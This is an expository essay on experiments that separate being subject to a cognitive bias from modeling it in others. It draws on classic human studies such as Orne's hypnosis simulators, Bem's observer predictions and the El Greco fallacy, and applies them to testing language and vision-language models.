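# Experimental designs that separate being subject to a bias from modeling it

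## What it means to be subject to a bias and to model one

In 1889, the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised the optical illusion now called the Müller-Lyer figure. Its most common form shows two straight lines of equal length. The fins at the ends of one line fold back over it like arrowheads, while those on the other spread outward. The line with the spreading fins usually looks longer, and still does after the viewer has measured both. Psychologists have catalogued many similar effects, in reasoning as well as in sight. People's estimates shift toward an irrelevant number they have just heard, and their choices change when someone describes the same options in different words. Researchers now give the same tests to AI systems.

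Most of those systems are language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece, using learned probabilities for what comes next. Developers train a language model on a very large amount of human writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. The prompt is everything the user supplies, including the question and any images. Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and experimenters often compare results with and without those steps. Experimenters usually put each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

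Suppose that a vision-language model is shown the Müller-Lyer figure, with the spreading fins on the top line, and answers, as a person would, "the top line looks longer". Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, points out that the model may give this answer because it sees a longer line, or because it recognizes the figure and has learned what people report. The second possibility covers two different cases, so the answer is consistent with three explanations. First, the fins may have shifted the model's own estimate of length, much as they shift a person's. Second, the estimate may be accurate, and the model may be using information about how fins affect human viewers. Third, the model may not have estimated the lengths at all, and may be repeating the captions of the many similar pictures in its training data.

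### Bias and the norm behind it

A bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that a stated norm treats as irrelevant. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the norm is physical length, which the fins don't affect. Someone whose guesses scatter evenly around the true length is inaccurate but not biased, because the errors aren't systematic.

The word "stated" is there because philosophers disagree about what bias is. Johnson (2024) describes two accounts in *Varieties of Bias*. On the functional account, a bias is any assumption that leads a system from ambiguous evidence to one conclusion. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which usually works well but occasionally produces an illusion. On the norm-theoretic account, which Thomas Kelly defends in his book *Bias*, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness.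 Kelly's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that seeing the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure as unequal is a mistake but not a bias. Similarly, a referee who misapplies a rule to both teams alike is incompetent but not biased.

This seems right as a point about ordinary English, but it matters little for the experiments, because an experimenter can name the norm, such as true length or expected winnings, and measure the departure from it, whatever one calls the result. The objection does rule out calling an answer biased without saying what it should have been. For example, relying on a number from a roulette wheel is an error, but relying on the same number may be sensible when it is the only clue available.

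Johnson also notes that biases are often hidden from those who have them. For example, it took vision science to discover the light-from-above assumption, because nobody notices it by introspection. Asking people whether they are biased is therefore a poor test, and there is no obvious reason to trust a language model's description of itself more than a person's.

### Being subject to a bias, modeling it, and recalling a known case

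Being subject to a bias means that the biasing factor shifts one's own judgment about the world. Modeling a bias means representing how that factor shifts other people's judgment, well enough to predict the shift. The two can occur together, separately or not at all.

A vision scientist looking at the Müller-Lyer figure is subject to the illusion, because one line looks longer to her, and can also model it, because she can predict that the line will look longer to other people. But people can also be subject to a bias and be surprised to find it in others. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) observes that the most famous experiments in social psychology and decision-making are famous for the vivid mismatch between what we confidently expect people to do and what they do.

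A system can also model a bias without being subject to it, at least in principle. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi et al., 2025) gives the example of two red circles of equal size, one of which looks bigger because of the black circles around it. A machine that is not subject to this illusion could still work out which circle a person means by "the larger red circle" if it has some model of how the picture looks to people. A simple program that counts the pixels in each line of the Müller-Lyer figure neither is subject to the illusion nor models it.

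How being subject to a bias relates to modeling it depends on how the predicting works. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about how people predict one another. Simulation theorists hold that we run the other person's situation through our own mental processes. Their opponents hold that we rely on a folk theory, a body of knowledge about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the difference with Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner. Most of us picture the banana that someone else is looking at by reusing our own visual system, but Rosanna produces the same mental image by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision. Someone who simulates will tend to carry her own biases into her predictions, whereas Rosanna could predict an illusion that had never fooled her.

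Saxe thinks the mistakes people make in predicting others count against pure simulation. We generally expect others to reason more rationally than they do, but in a few cases we expect them to be less rational than they are. In one study, spouses expected their partners to claim more credit for good events in the marriage, and accept less blame for bad ones, than the partners did. Someone who predicted others by accurately simulating their minds ought to make neither mistake.

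A language model's own judgment might shape its predictions about people, as in simulation, or its information about people might shape the answers that appear to be its own judgment. In both cases the model would give the same answer when asked about the lines and when asked about the viewers, so agreement between the two answers does not show whether the source is the model's judgment or its information about people.

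A model can also answer by recalling a known case, which means it recognizes a famous test or picture and gives the remembered answer, whatever this particular one contains. Recall can make a model seem either susceptible to a bias or immune to it. Textbooks explain that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer although the two are equal, and a model may seem to fall for the illusion or see through it depending on which of these facts it repeats. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that give the physically correct answer on classic figures and keep giving it after the figure has changed and the answer is wrong. This is why some researchers draw images that look like famous illusions but contain none.

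The distinction between recall and modeling is not perfectly sharp, since a language model's information about people comes largely from text in either case. Researchers can test for modeling by changing the stimulus and checking whether the answer changes with it. A system that models the Müller-Lyer illusion should predict that the illusion disappears when the fins are removed, and that the other line looks longer when the fins are swapped, whereas a system that only recalls the illusion gives the same answer each time.

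### Measuring the shift

A single answer cannot show a shift, so experimenters ask twice. One version of the question contains the inducer, meaning the part of the stimulus that produces the bias, such as the fins, the irrelevant number or the slanted wording. The other version leaves it out. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, follow this rule for every item in their collection of tests and define bias as the difference between the paired responses. In symbols, with B for the bias effect:

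B = answer with the inducer − answer without the inducer

If someone judges a bare line to be 100 millimeters long and the same line with fins to be 110, B is the difference, 10 millimeters. When the answers are choices, B is a difference between percentages. Subtracting removes tendencies unrelated to the bias. For example, a model that tends to choose the word "top", or whichever option comes first, will do so in both versions, so the tendency cancels out.

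There are three such effects to compare:

- B_own is the effect on a model's own judgment, the answer it gives when the question is about the matter itself.
- B_pred is the effect in its predicted human judgment, the answer it gives when the question is what people would say or choose.
- B_human is the effect in real people.

Some philosophers and researchers would object to the first of these because, in their view, a language model only predicts what a person would write and has no judgment of its own. The symbol stands for the answers to one kind of question, so its meaning doesn't depend on whether they are right.

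The endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, shows how these quantities work in humans. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave mugs to some students at Cornell University and treated the others as buyers. On average, owners wanted at least $5.40 to part with a mug, and buyers would pay at most $1.56. Ownership is the inducer, and B_human is the difference, $3.84. Each group then guessed the other's price. Owners thought buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers thought owners would ask $4.06. Each group's guess differed from its own price by about $2.50, so the students' B_pred was about a third smaller than B_human. Some students had been taught about the endowment effect in a course that used a mug experiment as the illustration. They predicted no better than the others, though nobody tested how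 much of the lecture they remembered.

The same comparison applies to a model, with the complication that recall can mimic most of the results.

| B_own | B_pred | Straightforward reading | What recall would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as B_human | Close to B_human | Subject to the bias and models it | Repeat the typical human answer to both questions |
| Near zero | Close to B_human | Models the bias without being subject to it | Repeat the whole textbook passage, truth and appearance |
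| Same direction as B_human | Near zero | Subject to the bias but does not model it | Repeat the human answer as its own and the correction as people's, which seems unlikely |
| Near zero | Near zero | Neither | Repeat "they are equal" to both questions |

Subtraction does not remove recall, because the inducer is often what makes a test recognizable. Without its fins, the Müller-Lyer figure is just two plain lines, which do not resemble a known illusion. A model that gives the textbook answer from memory whenever fins are present, and measures the lines whenever they are absent, will produce a substantial B_own even though the fins never affected its estimate of length.

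A near-zero B_own is evidence of immunity to the bias only if the model can detect a real difference in the target property (the property the question is about). A model that cannot compare lengths at all may also score near zero by giving the same useless answer with and without fins.

### Subjects whose training text describes the test

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, calls language models "a strange kind of test subject" because their training text contains detailed descriptions of the experiments run on them, including the expected results. Bose's example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person hears several others give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line and often goes along with them. A model that goes along may be responding to social pressure, may have recognized the experiment and given the answer expected of a subject,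 or may be reproducing memorized response statistics.

There is direct evidence that models have absorbed this kind of material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires, and reports that models accurately recall the items, understand the scoring schemes and can adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) finds strong signs that models which accept images were trained on the pictures and standard interpretations from classic projective tests, in which a psychologist asks someone to interpret an ambiguous image. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) hypothesizes that nearly all the illusion images in training data are genuine and have captions explaining the illusion, and that lookalikes without the illusion are very rare. If so, models have had little chance to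 learn that an image can look like a known illusion without being one.

A model that has seen an exam's answers in training scores too high on it. The effect of such contamination on tests for bias is unpredictable, because the literature records both the biased answer and the correct one, often in the same paragraph. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) argues that scientific reports can lead models to show a bias even when the reports describe it as a bias.

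Many psychology students have read about the Müller-Lyer illusion before they see it in a laboratory, but it affected their perception before they read about it and still does afterward. We can't assume that a language model has a separate faculty of judgment that is unaffected by its training text.

### Why the difference matters to someone taking advice

A doctor might ask a language model to assess a case when the notes contain a colleague's hasty first guess. If the model's estimate shifts toward that guess, the doctor gets the colleague's error back as an apparently independent second opinion. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) raises the general concern that biased outputs may influence users' judgments and decisions. A model that represents how early guesses influence doctors could base its assessment on the clinical findings and warn the doctor about the guess. In *Predicting Biased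 Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) see an opportunity for systems that predict when a user is susceptible to bias and intervene to help. The same predictions would be just as useful to a system designed to sell something.

Being free of bias isn't enough to make a good adviser, either. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* that a model can have its facts right but word them in a way that leads a clinician to a worse decision. Such an adviser might have a B_own of zero, but it either lacks a usable model of its reader or doesn't use the one it has.

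An adviser that works by recall is harder to spot, because it does well when tested on well-known examples. It can explain anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, and recognize the standard demonstration. But it may miss the anchoring in the doctor's notes, because the colleague's guess does not look like that demonstration.

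## How psychologists separated undergoing an effect from acting it out

People can also give the answer an experimenter expects without undergoing the effect. They come to a study with ideas about hypnosis or mental images, they often guess what the experimenter hopes to find, and most want to be helpful. Psychologists were already designing experiments to address this problem in the 1950s.

### Faking hypnosis

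Much of what hypnotized people do may come from their ideas about how hypnotized people behave. Martin Orne (1959), in *The nature of hypnosis*, tested this by inventing a symptom. Two psychology classes at Boston University heard essentially the same lecture on hypnosis and watched the same three people go into a trance. In one class, the demonstrators' dominant hands went rigid, which doesn't happen spontaneously in hypnosis. Experimenters later hypnotized nine volunteers from each class, without asking them to pretend and without knowing who had attended which lecture. Five of the nine who had seen the invented symptom showed rigidity in the dominant hand alone, and none of the others did.

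Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that convey an experimenter's hypothesis to the subject. To test whether these cues alone could produce a published result, he needed people who received all the cues but weren't hypnotized. He chose a result from 1951, when Ashley, Harper and Runyon reported that hypnotized people judged coins to be larger when the hypnotist told them they were poor than when he told them they were rich. The three researchers interpreted this as a change in how the coins looked.

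In the new experiment, seven students were deeply hypnotized and 11 were faking. An associate had privately asked the 11 to fool the hypnotist, Orne himself, who didn't know which students were faking or how many. Both groups produced the same pattern as the 1951 experiment, making their largest estimates when "poor" and their smallest when "rich". Two judges who had not seen the coin data then read interviews with the students and rated what each student thought the hypothesis was. Twelve students had made significantly larger estimates when "poor", and both judges thought all 12 had understood that this was the hypothesis. Of the five who had shown no difference, four had missed it according to at least one judge.

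Keeping the hypnotist ignorant of who is faking ensures that he treats both groups alike. It also makes the faking much more convincing. When the hypnotist knew that students were faking, they tended to smile and ask how they were doing. When they had a real chance of fooling him, they kept a straight face through electric shocks, and Orne could not reliably spot them, though he had expected to do so easily.

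The students told to fake hypnosis in 1959 came from the same pool as the hypnotized group, so some of them might have become hypnotized. Later versions used people who had tried several times to enter hypnosis and failed. As Orne (1971) explains in *The simulation of hypnosis*, highly hypnotizable people who try to simulate have trouble telling whether they are following the instruction or actually becoming hypnotized.

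### Snakes and acid

Rowland (1939) and Young (1952) had reported that hypnotized people would reach for a dangerous snake and throw acid at an assistant, while people who were awake shrank from doing so. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) repeated Young's procedure with groups of six students at the University of Sydney.

The experimenter told each student to pick up one of the most venomous snakes in Australia, then to take a dissolving coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and then to throw the acid in an assistant's face. Invisible glass protected the student from the snake, and a basin of soapy water was ready for the student's hand. Before the throw, the experimenter secretly swapped the acid for a harmless colored liquid.

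Five of the six hypnotized students did every task. The sixth became so upset during a warm-up task with a harmless lizard that the experimenters went no further with her. All six simulators, who had shown no response to hypnosis in at least two earlier sessions, attempted every task. Six more students knew they were a waking control group, and the experimenter made it just as clear that he expected them to comply. Five of them attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake task.

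Young's comparison had come out differently because he had pressed people less hard when they were awake. The Sydney experimenters also reproduced his result. The next day they asked the five students they had hypnotized, now awake, whether they would do the same things, in a way that suggested refusing was fine. The students generally refused, though two eventually reached for the snake and threw the acid, and another took out the coin. Faculty colleagues, who weren't experimental subjects, refused even to take out the coin.

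Most of those who complied said afterward that they had felt quite safe, because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some assumed the snake had no venom left. One thought the assistant was an illusion produced with mirrors. Orne and Evans conclude that these tasks couldn't show whether hypnosis can make people do terrible things, since students would do them without being hypnotized.

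### What a match proves, and what it leaves open

When simulators behave like the hypnotized students, this doesn't show that the hypnotized students were faking too. An actor can imitate a limp, but that is no reason to think people who limp are acting. Orne writes that the behavior in such cases may come from the cues in the experiment, but "could as easily be due to hypnosis."

The reasoning is easier to see as a likelihood ratio, the number by which a piece of evidence should multiply the odds of one explanation over another:

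strength of evidence for hypnosis = P(behavior if hypnotized) ÷ P(behavior if simulating)

In the Sydney experiment, the likelihood ratio was 5/6 divided by 6/6, or about 0.8, which is indistinguishable from 1 in groups of six. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a student's reaching for the snake is not evidence of either hypnosis or faking. The result does refute the stronger claim that only a hypnotized person could do such a thing, since a single unhypnotized person doing it is a counterexample.

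According to Orne, people on both sides of the debate over hypnosis misinterpreted the matching behavior of simulators and hypnotized subjects. Skeptics concluded that hypnosis was only simulation, and believers concluded that the simulators had been hypnotized without knowing it.

To learn about hypnosis itself, an experimenter needs behavior that simulators don't produce. Orne looked for it by having a colleague sit in view of the subject, then move behind the subject once the subject's eyes were closed. The hypnotist suggested that the colleague was still in the chair, waited until the subject seemed to see him there, and then told the subject to turn around and say who was standing behind. Hypnotized subjects almost always looked back and forth and reported seeing the same person twice. Only two of about 30 simulators did this. Most of the others denied seeing anyone or claimed not to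 recognize him, having reasoned that he could only be in one place. Orne gives no exact count for the hypnotized subjects, but if even 70 percent of them reported seeing him twice, the likelihood ratio would be above 10.

A later experiment tested what subjects did when they thought it was over. The hypnotist suggested that for 48 hours they would run a hand through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment". A receptionist then worked the word into conversation as they left the laboratory, and again when they returned the next day. Orne reports that the most hypnotizable subjects responded as readily to her as to the hypnotist. Every simulator responded in front of the hypnotist, but none responded to the receptionist on both days.

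Even a clear difference between the groups may not be caused by hypnosis, because being asked to simulate also changes behavior. For example, simulators say "I don't know" more often than hypnotized people when a question is ambiguous, presumably to avoid giving themselves away.

### Predicting a result from the outside

In the 1960s, the social psychologist Daryl Bem asked people to predict an effect instead of acting it out, as Orne's simulators had. He drew a bold conclusion from the accuracy of their predictions.

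The effect came from an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students who had just finished a boring task agreed, for either $1 or $20, to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Afterward, the $1 students rated the task more favorably than the $20 students did. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion. In his account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 could relieve their discomfort by coming to like the task.

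Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. He proposed that people infer their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. A student who praised the task for only a dollar concludes that he must have liked it. Bem played observers a recording about a student called Bob Downing, who had received one of the two payments, and asked them to estimate Bob's attitude. Their estimates followed the same pattern as the real students' ratings. Bem inferred that the real students had judged their own attitudes in the same way.

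In the notation of the previous section, he inferred a shared process from the similarity of B_pred and B_human. Jones, Linder and colleagues objected in 1968 that the observers could have reached the same answers in a different way. Howard Woodyard describes the dispute in *Self-perception, dissonance, and premanipulation attitudes*, using a version of the experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion. An observer who hears that someone wrote such an essay without pay may assume that the writer already held the unusual opinion. The original experiments explain the result by a change of mind, but this observer assumes there was none. When Jones and his colleagues told observers what the writers had thought beforehand, the observers' predictions no longer matched the writers' answers.

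Bem replied by comparing his method to a computer simulation, which gives the right output only if it receives the right input. If the real students paid no attention to their earlier opinions, then telling observers about those opinions gave the simulation the wrong input. Bem and McConnell later found that students who had written such an essay misremembered their earlier opinion as close to their new one. This finding fits Bem's account but doesn't contradict dissonance theory.

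The reply makes the theory hard to test with observers alone, because any failure can be blamed on the input they received. Woodyard therefore tested the essay writers themselves. Some students at the University of Windsor strongly favored abolishing tuition fees, and others were neutral. Twenty from each group wrote essays defending fees. If earlier opinions didn't matter, both groups should have ended with similar opinions. On a nine-point scale, where lower numbers meant stronger support for abolition, the strong supporters finished at 2.95 and the neutral group at 4.95. The strong supporters also moved 1.70 points toward the position in their essays, compared with 0.40 for similar students who wrote nothing, while the neutral writers barely moved. Because the strong supporters had little room to move further toward abolition, this is weaker support for dissonance theory than it looks,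 but it is a problem for Bem's assumption that earlier opinions don't matter.

The predictions depended on a small change in the instructions. In *Observers' Focus of Attention in the Simulation of Self-Perception*, Wegner and Finstuen (1977) played Bob's story to 100 students and asked half of them to imagine how he felt. The figures are the students' average estimates of his attitude to the task, on a scale from 0 to 10.

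| Instructions to observers | Bob receives $1 | Bob receives $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Bob's attitude, as in Bem's experiment | 8.12 | 6.56 |
| Imagine how Bob feels | 4.56 | 7.52 |

The observers who tried to put themselves in Bob's place predicted the reverse of what the real students had reported. Wegner and Finstuen think empathy drew attention to Bob's situation, including the money. Because one extra paragraph of instructions can reverse observers' predictions, a match between those predictions and the students' reports is poor evidence about what happened in the students' minds. Wording probably matters at least as much when someone asks a language model what people would say.

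### Tacit knowledge and mental images

Participants may also reproduce an effect because doing so is part of the task. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had people memorize a map of an imaginary island, picture it, and mentally scan from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart. Kosslyn took this as evidence that a mental image preserves distance, somewhat as a real picture does.

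Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed in *The Imagery Debate* (1981). His argument can be set out in steps:

1. To imagine scanning a map is to imagine what would happen if one were really looking across it.
2. People know that looking across a longer distance takes longer, even if they have never put this into words.
3. They can make their imagined scan take a correspondingly longer time.
4. So their times would increase with distance whatever form mental images take in the mind.
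5. The times are therefore not evidence that images are laid out like pictures.

Pylyshyn called the knowledge in the second step tacit. His objection differs from the worry about demand characteristics because it doesn't require participants to guess the hypothesis or want to please the experimenter. A person who imagines a stone falling will make it fall at a plausible speed, because that is what imagining a falling stone involves. The argument has the same asymmetry as the hypnosis experiments. It shows that the scanning times can't settle whether images have a picture-like form, but not that they lack one.

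Pylyshyn supported the first step by changing the task. When people had to give the compass direction from one landmark to another, which doesn't require imagining a journey, their response times no longer increased with distance.

Those who believe in picture-like images can challenge the second step instead by finding an effect that people don't know about, an approach that had already proved useful in hypnosis research. In 1935, Frank Pattie suggested to a hypnotized woman that she was blind in one eye, and she passed test after test. According to Orne, Pattie then devised a test based on a particularly obscure phenomenon. She failed it and admitted that she had worked out what the earlier tests required.

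Jonathan Winawer, Alexander Huk and Lera Boroditsky applied the idea to imagery in *A Motion Aftereffect from Visual Imagery of Motion* (2010). After staring at a waterfall, a person sees the rocks beside it drift upward. This motion aftereffect occurs because the visual system adapts to movement in one direction. The researchers asked people to imagine movement in one direction and then judge which way a field of dots was moving. Imagined motion shifted the judgments in the opposite direction, as real motion does. Someone guessing might well have predicted that imagining upward motion would make the dots seem to rise. The researchers also checked what participants expected, because anyone who knew about the aftereffect could have favored the direction it predicts when the dots were ambiguous.

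Asking people what they know about an effect may not be conclusive, because they could have tacit knowledge that they can't state. This explanation is less plausible for stranger effects. Someone who has never noticed the aftereffect and guesses its direction wrongly would have to tacitly know the right direction and use that knowledge instead of their stated guess. Knowledge also doesn't fully explain what people see, since the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even for people who know the lines are equal in length.

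### Distortions that should cancel out

El Greco, who painted in Spain around 1600, gave his figures stretched bodies. An eye defect that made everything look elongated would not explain this, although some people have suggested it, because his canvas would have looked elongated too. To make a painted figure look like the man in front of him, he would have had to give it normal proportions.

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl turned this mistake, the El Greco fallacy, into a test in *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found* (2014). One claim they tested was that holding a wide rod makes a doorway-like gap look narrower because the rod makes it harder to pass through. In the original experiment, people indicated the gap's width with a measuring tape.

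Suppose that the rod really does make gaps look 10 percent narrower. A gap of 100 centimeters then looks 90 centimeters wide, and a person matching it on the tape will stop at 90. Now replace the tape with a second adjustable gap, which should also look 10 percent narrower. The two will look equal when

0.9 × width of second gap = 0.9 × 100 centimeters

so the person should set the second gap to 100 centimeters, and the error should disappear. Firestone and Scholl found that it didn't. People holding the rod still set the second gap too narrow, so the original result can't have come from how the gap looked.

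They found the same thing with a claim about morality and brightness. People who had just recalled doing something unethical rated a room as darker, even when the numbers on the rating scale were replaced by patches of gray, which ought to have looked darker too. Both tests assume that a true distortion would affect the scene and the measuring device equally, and so cancel out. They don't identify what did cause the answers, which might have been a guess about the experiment's purpose or a real change in judgment.

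### Three rules for testing language models

Another design compares the subject with an informed simulator. This is easy to do with a language model, because the experimenter can give the same model the same test and tell it to answer as a typical person would. If the model gives the same biased answers with and without that instruction, the answers can't show whether its own judgment has shifted. But the comparison is weaker than it was in hypnosis research. Orne knew from earlier sessions who could be hypnotized, and an interviewer asked the simulators afterward what they had experienced. Nobody has an equally good way to establish that a model without the instruction wasn't already imitating people.

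Experimenters need effects that the subject cannot guess. An obscure phenomenon was enough to catch Pattie's subject, but a language model may have been trained on the paper that describes it. Testing a model therefore requires an unpublished effect, or at least a published one in a form that the model won't recognize.

One way to distinguish undergoing an effect from acting it out is to test a case where the effect should vanish. If the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure distort a model's estimate of length, putting the same fins on both lines should distort both estimates equally, and the model should judge equal lines to be equal. If it still picks the line people usually pick in the standard figure, its answer doesn't come from a distortion caused by the fins.

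## Comparing a model's own judgment with its prediction of human judgment

Orne needed some people to undergo hypnosis and others to fake it, but an experimenter can ask one language model for both its own judgment and its prediction of other people's. If a bias appears in only one of these answers, the model can't simply be giving the same answer to both questions.

### Two questions about one jar

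Suppose an experimenter photographs a jar of 100 beans with an irrelevant number, 400, on its label. People who see the photograph guess 140 beans on average. Other people who see the same jar without the number guess 100, so B_human is 40.

The experimenter shows the photograph to three vision-language models. In one conversation, she asks how many beans the jar contains. In another, she asks what people guessed, on average, when they saw this photograph. Suppose that without the number on the label, all three models answer 100 to both questions. With the number, they answer as follows:

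| Model | Own judgment | Predicted human judgment | B_own | B_pred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 138 | 2 | 38 |
| B | 136 | 138 | 36 | 38 |
| C | 136 | 104 | 36 | 4 |

Models A and C each show a dissociation. Model A predicts nearly the whole human shift, but its own estimate barely moves, so it has information about people's bias but doesn't reproduce that bias in its own estimate. Model C's estimate moves almost as far as a person's, yet it predicts that people will be nearly accurate. Deliberate imitation of people would be an odd explanation for this, since the model doesn't predict the shift it would be imitating.

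Model B's matching answers don't show whether the anchor biases the model or the model only predicts that it biases people, because the answers could come from a shifted estimate, from information about people, or from recall of a standard anchoring test.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, show how much an answer can change when related questions share a conversation. They described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and said that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models estimated the chance that this person was the doctor and, earlier or later in the same conversation, the percentages of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery. They nearly always put the figure for nurses at exactly zero. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the percentages first, its estimate that the person was the doctor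 was 100 percent in all 210 conversations. When it gave them afterward, its median estimate was 95 percent. The order also affected people, but less. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum), the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

Even with separate conversations, one jar can't show where Model B's prediction came from. Many jars can, provided that the model's own shifts sometimes differ from people's. Here are three more invented jars, with the shift that each label produces:

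| Jar | People's shift | Model's own shift | Prediction if it follows the model's own judgment | Prediction if it follows information about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The two kinds of prediction are almost the same for the first jar but far apart for the others. With a few hundred items, the experimenter can test whether the model's predictions correlate with its own shifts after controlling for people's shifts. If they do, the two answers have something in common besides accurate information about people. The correlation doesn't show which answer influenced the other. It also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. A model that always predicts half the human shift will correlate perfectly with people, so the experimenter has to report the average shifts too. If the model's own shifts match people's on every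 jar, the test can't distinguish the two kinds of prediction, which is the same problem she had with Model B.

### Gambles and the meaning of "you"

One of the largest comparisons of this kind used gambles. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff, with each possible payoff weighted by its probability. A sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10 both have an expected value of $5. People often choose the option with the lower expected value, for instance when they prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average.

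*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 choices between two gambles from a large existing dataset. At least 15 people had faced each choice five times. The researchers asked several models which gamble a person would choose, what proportion of people would choose each one, and which one "you" choose. They posed each question with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

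They then measured how closely the answers followed a simple rule, which is always to take the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. GPT-4o's answers had these correlations:

| GPT-4o's task | With the rule, no reasoning | With the rule, after reasoning | With people's choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one person | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
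| Predict the proportion | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Choose as "you" | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.90 for the "you" task, while a table in its appendix gives 0.93.)

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would follow expected value far more closely than they do. Its answers without reasoning weren't especially humanlike either. When the researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to the quick predictions of a related model, GPT-4-Turbo, a mixture fit best. The model seemed to treat people as roughly rational most of the time and to ignore the probabilities in the remaining cases.

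It is unclear whether the "you" task measured GPT-4o's own judgment. Liu and colleagues intended it as a simulation of a human participant, and the prompt promised "you" a cash bonus of 10 percent of the winnings, which makes very little sense for a language model. But the prompt never told the model to answer as a person. If GPT-4o was choosing the gamble it judged better, the experiment measured both own judgment and prediction, and the model would fit the "neither" row of the table in the first section, since both its choices and its predictions were close to the norm. If it was playing a participant, the experiment measured only prediction, in three ways. An experimenter who wants to measure own judgment would do better to ask which gamble pays more on average, because that question has a correct answer and doesn't require the model to want money.

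The prediction tasks also have a problem. All three prompts said that the chooser's goal was to maximize the dollars received, which gives a model some reason to calculate the expected value and assume that the person will do the same.

Even so, GPT-4o seems to have had better information about people than it used. The researchers also asked it to predict a monkey's choices. After reasoning, its predictions for the monkey had a correlation of 0.63 with real people's choices, compared with only 0.53 to 0.55 for its predictions for men and women of various ages. When a model predicts too little bias, the question may have failed to bring out information the model has.

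Saxe observed that people also expect others to be more rational than they are, and the models' assumption may come from this. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed models 47 choices that someone had made between bags of candy, and asked which choices most strongly suggested that the person liked a particular candy. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. Human writing contains many of people's beliefs about one another, and a model could learn those beliefs without learning how people actually gamble. Testing this directly would require people's own predictions about the gambles, which Liu and colleagues didn't collect.

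The models in this study date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The problem with "you" doesn't depend on the model, so it will affect any newer test that uses the same wording.

### Playing a game and predicting the players

An experimenter can also have a model play a game and, separately, predict the moves of people who played it. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a collection of 24 cognitive tasks, does this with three games. Most of the models were built to return a choice immediately, without writing any text.

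In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches cards by a hidden rule, such as color or shape, and learns only whether each match was right. The rule sometimes changes without warning. To predict a person's next move, a model is given the person's earlier moves and assigns a probability to each of the four possible moves. Its score is the average of −log(probability of the move the person made), so lower is better. Assigning every move an equal probability gives a score of log 4, or 1.386. When a model plays the game itself, it is given its own earlier moves, and its score is the percentage of correct matches.

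The best player among the seven models with downloadable weights was Nox, but it predicted people worse than equal guessing did. The best predictor was Minitaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices. This looks like a split between playing well and understanding the players, but it depends on the readout, which is the rule for turning a model's probabilities into a move:

| | Score for predicting people (lower is better) | Correct matches, original readouts | Correct matches, always the most probable move | Correct matches, move drawn at random by probability |
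|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nox | 1.552 | 32.1% | 32.1% | 28.7% |
| Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% | 34.3% | 27.1% |
| Guessing | 1.386 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the original comparison, Nox always made its most probable move, while Minitaur's moves were partly random. When both made their most probable move, Minitaur was the best player as well as the best predictor. None of these models played the game well, and people got only 50 percent right, so the dispute is over a few percentage points just above chance.

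In the Horizon task, a player chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs after seeing some results from each. Of the seven models, Nox earned the most and also predicted people's choices best. Its prediction score was 0.408, where lower is better and giving both machines equal probability would score 0.693. Minitaur was nearly tied at 0.409, and the predictions covered the choices of only six people, so the ranking is weak evidence.

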